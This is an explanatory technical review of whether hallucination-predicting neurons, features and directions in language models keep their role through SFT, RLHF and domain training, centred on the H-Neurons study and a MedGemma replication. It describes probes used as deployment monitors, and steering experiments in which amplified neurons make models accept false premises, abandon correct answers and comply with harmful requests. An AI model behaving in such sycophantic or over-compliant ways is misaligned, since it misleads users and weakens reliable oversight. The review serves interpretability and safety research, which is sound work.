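# Do behavior-associated neurons keep their role through fine-tuning and RLHF?

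## Neurons, features and directions, and how to test whether training moved them

Behavior-associated neurons are hidden units in a language model whose activity predicts, or helps cause, a behavior such as inventing facts, refusing a request or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Researchers have found small sets of them in many open models. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used only fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons to predict, well above chance, whether its answer to a trivia question was false. Other researchers make similar claims about directions and learned features, which spread over many neurons.

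Models keep changing, though. A developer tunes a base model for chat and later updates it, and someone downstream may train it again on medical or legal text. If a team's hallucination detector depends on thirty neurons, it will still run after the model is retrained, because neurons with the same indices still exist. But its scores may no longer track hallucination, and the team can't tell from the scores alone. Rebuilding the detector for every release takes fresh labeled data, while the old detector may fail to flag hallucinations.

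### The components

A language model of the usual kind is a stack of layers. For every token of text, the layers share a vector of a few thousand numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Part of each layer (attention) moves information between tokens. The other part, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on each token separately, and this is where the neurons are. In the gated design that Gao and colleagues describe, neuron $j$ takes the stream vector $x$ and computes an activation

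$$z_j = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x),$$

after which the layer adds $z_j d_j$ to the stream. Here $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the neuron's input weights, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $d_j$ is the vector of output weights. The input weights settle which patterns raise the activation, and the output weights settle what the layer adds to the stream when that happens. Every neuron has an address, its layer and its index within the layer.

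A direction is a vector in the space of a layer's activations. Researchers often find one by averaging activations over prompts that show a behavior and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. They can then measure how far the residual stream points along the direction. Adding the direction to the stream can change what the model does. A direction isn't tied to a single neuron, because any neuron's output weights may point partly along it.

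A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 features with 50 active at a time. According to earlier work they cite, two autoencoders share only about 30% of their features even when trained on identical data, so it is safer to compare two versions of a model by applying the same autoencoder to both.

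A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's activations and outputs a score for some property. It isn't part of the model. A monitor is a probe used in deployment that raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold.

"Sparse component" can mean thirty neurons out of 300,000, a feature that is inactive on most text, or a probe with thirty nonzero weights. People sometimes even use the term for a single direction, although a direction may involve every coordinate of the residual stream. A claim that a sparse component survived fine-tuning is hard to assess without knowing which kind it is.

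### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. It produces the base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training then uses comparisons between responses, either to train a reward model for reinforcement learning (RLHF) or to train the model directly (DPO). Many recent pipelines end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the model's answers to problems such as mathematics questions. The finished model is called the instruct model. Some developers skip stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Others may later train the finished model on text from a specific domain, sometimes on enough of it to amount to more pretraining.

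Any of the later stages can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. The developer chooses which matrices to adapt. Chen and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and the added parameters amounted to 0.37% of the model's total. This setup leaves every feed-forward neuron's weights unchanged, though its inputs may change.

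### Why an index carries over to a descendant

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their input and output weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that a layer with $d$ neurons therefore has $d!$ equivalent orderings. The random starting values determine which neuron ends up at index 507, so an index can't be used to match neurons across separately trained models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models from five random seeds by correlating every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart, at any index, that consistently fired on the same inputs.

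Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and changes each one slightly, so there is no reason to expect it to reorder the neurons. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruct versions and found an average cosine above 0.99 between corresponding weights (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Wang then shuffled the 8,960 neurons in one layer of a base model. The layer's output stayed the same to within rounding error, but the cosine with the instruct version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. The high cosine therefore depends on the neurons having kept their positions.

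Heavy domain training weakens the match. The Coder and Math versions of Qwen2.5, which their developers trained further from the same base models on code or mathematics, had cosines of only 0.52–0.75 with those bases. These are still far above 0.002, so index 507 in the Coder model probably does descend from index 507 in the base, though it has changed substantially.

### Four tests of persistence

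Set overlap is measured by repeating the selection on both versions of the model and counting the (layer, index) pairs that appear in both lists. It is usually reported as the Jaccard overlap, the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) selected the 200 neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. The base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B shared 17 of them, a Jaccard overlap of 17/383, or 0.04; those of Qwen2.5-3B shared 28. Comparing how the selected neurons are spread over layers can't replace this count, because the spread can stay similar while the individual neurons change. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), which looks for small sets of neurons with an outsized effect on the model, reports nearly the same layer profile before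 and after instruction tuning in every model family, but many of the individual neurons in Gemma 3 had been replaced.

The weight-change method compares a neuron's old and new weights directly, without a selection step. Gao and colleagues calculate one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new weights, separately for input and output weights, then standardize and average the two values. They rank each neuron against all the others in its model. The ranking matters because a cosine similarity of 0.99 is unremarkable if every neuron has one.

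In a readout transfer test, researchers train a probe on one version of the model, freeze it and apply it to the other. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing scores 0.5. Gao and colleagues chose it over accuracy because fine-tuning shifts the overall size of activations, which can make a fixed threshold inaccurate without changing the ranking. A good score still has to be compared with the score from random neurons. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, selected neurons beat random ones mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300 neurons. A 300-neuron probe that transfers well may therefore show only that the signal is spread across many neurons.

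The causal test is to make the same intervention on the same component in both versions, such as setting its activation to zero, and compare how behavior changes. Herring and colleagues did something close to this and saw different effects in base and instruct models, but they selected neurons separately in each version, so they compared the roles of two largely different sets of neurons.

A hypothetical example shows how the tests can give different results. Neuron 507 in layer 12 has an average activation of 2.0 when the model makes up a citation and 0.5 when the citation is real. That gap is the fifth largest in the model, so the neuron is included when the twenty with the largest gaps are selected, and an alarm that triggers above 1.25 works well. Setting the neuron to zero reduces the share of answers with made-up citations from 40% to 30%.

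The developer then trains the model further. The neuron's weights barely move (cosine 0.999), but earlier layers now supply a stronger input, and the two averages rise to 4.0 and 2.5. The gap and the scatter are unchanged, so AUROC holds steady, but the old alarm threshold now flags nearly every citation. Thirty other neurons now have wider gaps, so neuron 507 drops out of the top twenty. Later layers have also stopped responding to its output, so setting it to zero has no effect. Neuron 507 therefore passes the tests of weight change and readout transfer but fails those of set overlap and causal role. Conversely, the cosine can fall while the neuron keeps its old role, if the patterns in the stream rotate and the neuron's weights rotate with them.

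Persistence means that the same component keeps the same role after training. A claim of persistence should include the test used, since 507 persisted as a readout but not as a cause. Migration means that the behavior or signal remains but other components now carry it, for example if zeroing some of those thirty neurons now reduced made-up citations. Repurposing means that an existing component takes on a new role or becomes active in new contexts, as 507 would if it began responding to invented court cases as well.

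### What overlap to expect

An overlap count needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison, and the floor is the overlap expected by chance. If two sets of $k$ neurons are drawn at random from a pool of $N$, each neuron in one set has probability $k/N$ of being in the other, so the expected number shared is about $k^2/N$. Llama-3.2-1B has roughly 131,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 200 would share 0.3 of a neuron on average. That floor is slightly too low for judging Herring and colleagues' result, because over 80% of their neurons in both versions were in the last three layers. Random sets with the same concentration would share about 1.2 neurons. Herring and colleagues found 17 shared neurons, well above both figures.

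The ceiling is the overlap between repeated selections on the same model with resampled data, and it can be low. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the hallucination-neuron selection five times on Gemma 3 4B for each of three question sets and got average Jaccard overlaps of 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45. At 0.47, two lists of ten neurons share about six, with no retraining in between. This happens because neurons come in correlated groups, and their selection method, a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, tends to keep one member of such a group more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 correlated above 0.7 with some neuron outside the selection. An overlap of 0.40 between two versions of a model would therefore be close to full persistence if the ceiling were 0.47, but a large loss if it were 0.90.

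Two sets of neurons can also overlap far more than chance predicts and still differ substantially. From a pool of 348,160 neurons, Cavus and colleagues selected ten using general trivia and eight using biomedical questions, and four neurons were in both sets. The probability of that overlap by chance is around $10^{-17}$, yet six of the ten trivia neurons and four of the eight biomedical ones were not in the other set.

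Training runs also add noise. Chen and colleagues recorded which pairs of autoencoder features were active together in Qwen3-1.7B, kept the 10,000 strongest pairs, and repeated the same short SFT run with different seeds. The base and tuned models differed by 0.057–0.061 (one minus the Jaccard overlap), while two tuned models differed from each other by 0.034–0.038. The difference between runs was therefore more than half as large as the apparent effect of SFT. Most studies compare a single base model with a single descendant, so they can't separate the effect of a training stage from variation between runs.

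### How far post-training moves the weights

Most of the change in a model's weights happens in pretraining. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how much the weights changed between released checkpoints of several open models, as a fraction of the weights' overall size (norm). Shiromani also compared how much each change shifted the model's next-token predictions with the shift caused by a random change of the same size.

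| Stage | Change relative to weight norm | Effect compared with a random change |
|---|---|---|
| Late stretch of pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | about 1× |
| SFT | 0.15–0.16 | about 5× |
| RLVR from the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | about 390–1,500× |
| DPO | 0.0001–0.001 | about 380–22,600× |

The size of the change depends on the training recipe. Wang's base-to-instruct changes ranged from 0.006 for Mistral-7B to 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that SFT changed the weights of two Qwen2.5 models two to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. LoRA can also reduce the change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that LoRA moved the feed-forward weights about a seventh as much as full fine-tuning did, although the two runs used models of different sizes.

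Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints and found 68.5–96% of parameters effectively unchanged after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar preference methods. After SFT the share was only 6–15%. Even after reinforcement learning, most behavior-associated neurons probably have some changed weights, because the changes are spread over nearly all weight matrices in every layer and a neuron has thousands of weights.

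Part of the sparsity also comes from number formats. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, so a small enough update is lost to rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that, within a single training system, under 1% of the bfloat16 weights changed at each step, while nearly all the full-precision copies did. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) allows for the format in its count and still finds that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after SFT. However, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) counted about 98% of parameters as changed in every Qwen3-14B variant it examined, and reinforcement learning moved those weights about as far as one of the SFT runs did. It is safer to conclude that reinforcement learning usually makes very small changes, and that the number of weights counted as changed depends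 heavily on the counting method.

Small weight changes make it plausible that a neuron keeps its role. A neuron whose weights have hardly moved responds to nearly the same patterns and adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) likewise finds that tuned models share most of their features with the base. This isn't proof, because small changes in many layers can add up to a different input for a neuron whose own weights have barely changed. As the last column of the table shows, a DPO update a thousandth the size of the weights can move the model's predictions thousands of times as much as a random change of that size. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) suggests how this can happen. It splits post-training updates into a part that strengthens or weakens a weight matrix's existing input-to-output routes and a part that rewires the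 matrix, connecting inputs to different outputs. Dropping the first part lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks by at most 4.3 points in 24 of 25 cases, so most of the gain came from rewiring. Rewiring could give a neuron a new role, or leave it active with nothing downstream responding to it, and a cosine of 0.99 would not rule out either. In Chen and colleagues' Qwen3 runs, LoRA left every feed-forward weight unchanged, yet the pattern of features active together shifted by more than the difference between reruns.

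## Hallucination neurons traced from chat models back to base models

Gao and colleagues identified hallucination neurons, which they call H-Neurons, in instruct models, then tested whether the same neurons predicted hallucination in the corresponding base models. They conclude that the neurons arise in pretraining and that instruction tuning changes them little. They have good evidence that the neurons already predicted hallucination in at least some of the base models, but they did not test whether the neurons affected those models' behavior.

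### Selecting the neurons

The team sampled ten responses from a model to each of a set of questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Because a single wrong answer may be due to chance, they kept only 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that gave the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

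For every neuron they computed a contribution score called CETT. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) introduced it as "cumulative errors of tail truncation", a measure of how much a layer's output suffers when its weak neurons are dropped. As *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) restates the formula, it is the size of the dropped neurons' combined output divided by the size of the layer's whole output. Gao and colleagues use the same ratio for one neuron at a time. If neuron $j$ has activation $z_{j,t}$ at token $t$ and output weights $d_j$, its score is

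$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\,d_j\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}, \qquad h_t = \sum_k z_{k,t}\,d_k,$$

where $h_t$ is everything the feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream at that token. They average the score over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens.

Suppose the stream had only two coordinates. A neuron with output weights (0.3, 0.4) and an activation of 2 on the first answer token adds (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. If the whole layer adds (3, 4), which has length 5, the neuron's CETT is 0.2. On the second answer token, its activation is −1 and the layer's output again has length 5, so its score is 0.1 and its average over the two tokens is 0.15. Real scores are far smaller because thousands of neurons contribute to each layer's output. The score is also the same for positive and negative contributions of equal size. A second neuron that added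 (−0.6, −0.8) on the first token would also score 0.2, even though the two contributions would cancel out.

A logistic regression takes these averages as inputs and estimates the probability of a hallucination as $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, where $x$ holds one score per neuron and $\theta$ one weight per neuron. Each response supplies two training examples, one from its answer tokens and one from the rest. Only the answer tokens of a wrong response count as positive, which gives 1,000 positive examples and 3,000 negative ones. The negatives are meant to exclude neurons that are active on any factual answer or throughout a response. (The paper's label formula swaps right and wrong answers, evidently by mistake, since the surrounding text matches the labeling described here.)

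The regression minimizes its prediction error plus an L1 sparsity penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them. The team chose $\lambda$ to maximize the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The size of the set therefore depends partly on tuning and is not a count of all the neurons that carry information about hallucination. The method selected about 35 neurons in Gemma-3-4B (0.10 per thousand) and about nine in Llama-3.1-8B.

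### Detection in six instruct models

For the evaluation, the team sampled one response per question and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. As a baseline, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Besides TriviaQA, they used NQ-Open (general questions based on Wikipedia), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist (questions about invented things, such as a fictitious medicine). Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent with the selected neurons, then with the random ones.

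| Model | Neurons per thousand | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
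| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat random ones by 14 to 20 points in every model. The classifiers were trained only on trivia but also worked on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues later replicated the detection result, though with an unstable set of neurons. On invented entities, the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, worse than random neurons or guessing, although Gao and colleagues write that the selected neurons do better in every model and setting.

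Random neurons also beat guessing in nearly every case, so almost any handful of neurons carries some signal. In Mistral-7B they reached 80.9% on invented entities. That may be because a faithful response to a question about a fictitious medicine has to be a refusal or correction, which is probably easy to tell apart from an answer.

It's less clear what the H-Neurons respond to. The reliably right and reliably wrong responses come from different questions, and the wrong ones presumably concern more obscure facts, so a neuron could separate the two groups by reacting to unfamiliar names without tracking falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that false answers based on strong learned associations look much like correct recall. If this is right,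 H-Neurons may miss confident misconceptions. Their presence in base models would also be less surprising, because a model first learns which names are common during pretraining.

How well the selected neurons predict hallucination also depends on the kind of question. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the selection on five instruct models in six domains. Their classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. The classifiers trained on trivia scored between 0.51 and 0.63 in other domains. Some of these domains are very different from trivia, such as classifying the sentiment of financial phrases or finding vulnerabilities in code, and "hallucination" there just means a wrong answer. Vaddi and Vaddi also computed CETT without dividing by the layer's output. Their result is therefore compatible with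 the transfer to BioASQ, but it narrows the claim. The role that Gao and colleagues went on to look for in base models is predicting wrong answers to short factual questions.

### The link to over-compliance

To test whether the neurons influence behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the instruct models generated text. Scaling a single neuron's activation changes its CETT almost in proportion, because one neuron barely affects the total output of a real layer. In the two-coordinate example, doubling the activation would raise the score only from 0.2 to 0.33, because the layer's total output also grows.

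Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading context, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Suppressing them had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues call this tendency over-compliance and see hallucination as one form of it, in which the model supplies an answer because the user asked for one.

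The trend was uneven. In some models compliance dipped at intermediate scaling factors, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to give way to objections rose and then fell. The three larger models shifted less, with an average slope of about 2.4, against 3.0 in the three smaller ones. This difference may reflect the share of neurons scaled rather than model size, since the team scaled 0.35 per thousand of the neurons in Mistral-7B but only 0.01 per thousand in Llama-3.3-70B.

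Gao and colleagues do not report scaling random neurons for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the shift comes from these neurons and how much from disturbing the model. In their test of misleading contexts, the prompt asks the model to answer from the supplied text, so a rise in "compliance" may be ordinary instruction-following.

Vaddi and Vaddi did include random neurons, and they measured wrong answers instead of compliance. Across three instruct models, setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling their activations had no significant effect either. Both sets of results could be right if the neurons affect whether a model goes along with the user but not whether it can recall the answer. So even in instruct models, it's uncertain whether H-Neurons cause the factual errors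 they predict.

### Two comparisons with the base models

For the readout test, Gao and colleagues took the classifier from each instruct model and kept its neurons and weights unchanged. They gave the corresponding base model questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ. Since a base model continues text and may not answer, they added a line reading "Answer:" after each question and cut off the output at the first line break. They then computed CETT scores on the base model's own answers, ran the classifier on these scores and measured how well it ranked wrong answers above right ones.

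The classifiers had an AUROC above 0.5 for all six base models on all three question sets. For the two Mistral models, their AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86, even though they had not been fitted to those base models.

Gao and colleagues report accuracy for the instruct models and AUROC for the base models, which rules out a direct comparison. A rough conversion is possible, though. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the classifier's threshold lies halfway between them. An accuracy of $a$ then corresponds to an AUROC of

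$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(a)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mistral-7B's accuracy of 78.4% becomes an AUROC of about 0.87. On these assumptions, the classifier works about as well on the base model as on the instruct model it came from.

The conversion also shows why 0.5 is too low a baseline. A classifier using random neurons in the instruct version of Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 68.4%, which converts to an AUROC of 0.75. Gao and colleagues didn't apply the random-neuron classifiers to the base models, so an AUROC of 0.70 there would beat guessing but might be no better than random neurons. This probably doesn't undermine the Mistral result, because random neurons in the Mistral instruct models reached only about 62%, or an AUROC of 0.66.

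The second comparison ranks each model's neurons by weight change, from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). Randomly chosen neurons would average 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

The average rank is the chance that a selected neuron changed less than a random neuron from the same model. An average of 0.97 is therefore a strong result, while 0.58 is a weak tendency, though the reported p-value (below 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation. Most neurons' weights barely change in post-training, so a high rank mainly shows that these neurons were not among the few that changed a lot.

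The high ranks may reflect the length of the neurons' output vectors rather than their role. An update of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one, so neurons with long output vectors would look stable whatever their role. Gao and colleagues' selection may favor such neurons, because they tend to have large CETT scores. L1 regularization favors inputs with large values, which need only small coefficients, unless the researcher standardizes the inputs first, and Gao and colleagues don't mention doing so. Comparing the selected neurons with others whose output vectors are of similar length would test this explanation.

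The measure of weight change also omits the gate weights ($g_j$), which help determine when the neuron is active. It covers only the up-projection ($u_j$) and the output weights ($d_j$), so a neuron could rank near 1 and still respond to different inputs because its gate had changed.

### Do the neurons originate in pretraining and persist?

The backward transfer is evidence that the selected neurons in the Mistral models, and perhaps in the others, already carried information about wrong answers by the end of pretraining. Gao and colleagues used no earlier checkpoints, so it doesn't show when in pretraining this information appeared. They suggest that next-token prediction is responsible, because it rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, so the model learns to guess. This is plausible, but they didn't train models on other objectives to test it.

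Testing backward from the instruct model makes persistence harder to establish, because it selects only neurons that are predictive after tuning. Suppose that 100 neurons predicted hallucination in a base model and 70 of them stopped doing so after post-training. Selecting on the instruct model could return the other 30, all of which would pass the backward test. To count the losses, researchers would have to select neurons on the base model and follow them forward, or select on both versions and compare the lists, and Gao and colleagues did neither.

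They also ran no causal test on a base model, since all of their scaling experiments used instruct models. Stable weights can't replace such a test, as the example of neuron 507 showed. It's also unclear what over-compliance would mean in a model that hasn't learned to treat its input as a request. In a base model, the neurons might respond to unfamiliar names but have little effect on the output. Post-training could then have changed later layers so that the same activity made the model more likely to go along with the user. The classifier would still transfer back to the base model and the neurons' weights would still look stable, but the neurons would have been repurposed, because their causal role would be new.

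The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could prompt the base model with several worked examples so that it answers questions, scale the same neurons, and count how often it answers wrongly or accepts a false premise. They would need to do the same with random neurons for comparison. If the effects matched those in the instruct model, the claim that the neurons keep their role would be much stronger.

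### Forward causal tests on features and directions

Other researchers have run causal tests of whether features found in base models keep their role in chat models, though not on H-Neurons. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 base models. They found one feature that is active on the names of athletes, films, songs and cities the model has learned facts about, and another that is active on unfamiliar names. They then added each feature's direction to the residual stream of the instruct model.

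Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2B model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented details about a player who doesn't exist. The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the residual stream, but Ferrando and colleagues tested ten random features at the same strength for comparison. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

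The developers trained the instruct model to decline to answer when it lacks knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues therefore conclude that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism for recognizing names. Something similar may have happened to H-Neurons, but the result can't be applied to individual neurons because a feature's direction spreads over many of them.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the causal role of a truthfulness direction changed very little through post-training. They gave models simple statements to judge, such as whether a city is in a certain country, and computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The direction was nearly the same in the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They then used it to flip the model's answers between true and false,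 measuring the effect on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift. In the instruct model, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 across six sets of statements, and the instruct model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. The results for Mistral-7B were similar.

The same intervention has nearly the same effect before and after post-training, which is the kind of evidence the H-Neurons study lacks. This makes it more likely that hallucination signals in general survive post-training. However, judging a supplied statement is a different task from producing an answer, and a direction can stay the same while the neurons that contribute to it change.

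Du and colleagues also included a model that had gone through SFT alone, whereas Gao and colleagues compared only the base and chat models. Gao and colleagues attribute the weight changes to SFT, but the models' developers also used other training methods. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), post-training combined distillation from a larger instruct model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from human feedback, code execution and mathematics problems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes repeated rounds of SFT and DPO. One of these stages could have weakened the neurons' role and a later one restored it, and a comparison of only the base and chat models would not show this.

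Mistral-Small may come closer to isolating the effect of SFT. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* announcement, the tested model's predecessor was trained without reinforcement learning or synthetic data. If the same is true of version 3.1, its high AUROC is little evidence of how RLHF affects H-Neurons. Lighter training wouldn't by itself explain the average rank of 0.97, because the ranking compares neurons within one model, and a small update to every neuron would still leave the average at 0.5. Separating the effects of SFT and RLHF requires checkpoints from after each stage, which researchers have since used to study sycophancy.

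## Hallucination neurons before and after medical training

In a September 2026 replication, Cavus and colleagues selected hallucination neurons separately in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a related model that Google trained on medical data. Three neurons appeared in both lists, far more than chance would produce, but most appeared in only one. Repeat measurements on Gemma alone suggest that most of this turnover has causes other than medical training.

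### What the medical training was

According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google built MedGemma from the pretrained Gemma 3 checkpoint rather than the chat model. It first tuned the image encoder on over 33 million medical images with text, most of them small patches of tissue slides. It then continued pretraining so that the language model could work with the new encoder. Medical images and their captions made up 10% of the data for this stage. Google added no text-only medical data until post-training, when the model learned to imitate a larger instruct model's answers to medical exam questions and to 200,000 synthetic questions. Reinforcement learning followed. MedGemma 4B answers 64.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, correctly, compared with 50.7% for the Gemma 3 chat model.

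MedGemma and the chat model were therefore trained separately from the same checkpoint, so their neuron indices match. But any difference between them combines the effect of the medical data with the difference between two post-training runs. A neuron on both lists probably had a related role in the shared checkpoint, although two similar training recipes could also have given it that role independently. Cavus and colleagues tested the first release of MedGemma. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer version, which Google trained on more medical data.

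### Detection in both models

Cavus and colleagues simplified the original procedure. Like Gao and colleagues, they used only questions that a model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, but they counted refusals as wrong instead of excluding them. They also kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, including any whose activity predicted a correct answer. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the number of neurons selected.

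| Question set | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 (9) | 0.735 (4) |
| BioASQ | 0.974 (8) | 0.955 (7) |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 (4) | 0.612 (2) |

All six classifiers did better than chance, so the detection result replicates. If the models declined many biomedical questions, refusals may partly explain the very high scores on BioASQ, because a refusal is probably easy to recognize.

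Cavus and colleagues also write that their margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but the two sets of margins use different measures. The original margins are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons, while the new ones are the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5. With the bell-curve conversion used earlier, the original accuracy of 76.9% on TriviaQA corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, slightly better than the replication's 0.811. Cavus and colleagues also describe the original figures as coming from a different model family, but the figures they quote are Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-4B.

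MedGemma scored lower than Gemma on every question set, but the differences may only reflect variation between runs. Gemma's AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.628 to 0.702 in a second run, a change almost as large as the biggest gap between the two models.

### Why the selection is partly arbitrary

The L1 penalty used in the selection adds up the absolute values of the weights. Suppose neurons A and B both rise by one unit when the model hallucinates, and their weights in the classifier must total 2. Putting 2 on A, 2 on B, or 1 on each gives the same predictions and the same L1 penalty. An L2 penalty adds up the squares instead, which gives 4 for either neuron alone and 2 for the even split, so an L2 regression keeps both.

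If B's signal is 1% weaker in one sample of questions, B alone would need a weight of 2.02. The L1 penalty is then 2.00 for A alone, 2.01 for an even split and 2.02 for B alone, so the regression drops B. In another sample A might be 1% weaker, and the regression would drop A. With an L2 penalty, the penalty for an even split is still about half that for either neuron alone, so the regression keeps both.

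*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves a version of this for linear regression. When two noisy measurements of the same hidden quantity are equally good, the L1 method tends to select either one with equal probability. A standard remedy is to combine the two penalties. The combination can still drop variables, but it tends to keep correlated ones together with similar weights (*Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities*, 2019).

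Further training can have the same effect as a new sample. If it made B's signal 2% stronger, B would replace A on the list, although both neurons would still carry the signal.

### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a behavior depends on a small set of neurons. Their results for Gemma 3 4B are below. Where there are three figures, they are for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, in that order. A bootstrap run repeats the neuron selection on training examples drawn at random with replacement.

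| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | over 30% | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard overlap between five bootstrap runs | below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Share of the L1 list that also ranks at the top under L2 | below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Drop in accuracy on suppression, compared with random neurons from the same layers | no extra effect | 2.4 points, against 1.4 (TriviaQA only) |
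| Jaccard overlap between lists from different question sets | near zero | 0.286, 0.077 and 0 for the three pairs |

The top three rows all result from selecting among correlated neurons, so they aren't independent evidence. Cavus and colleagues don't report what share of all the model's neurons have a close correlate, so 19 out of 22 may be normal. Either way, an equally good list could contain mostly different neurons.

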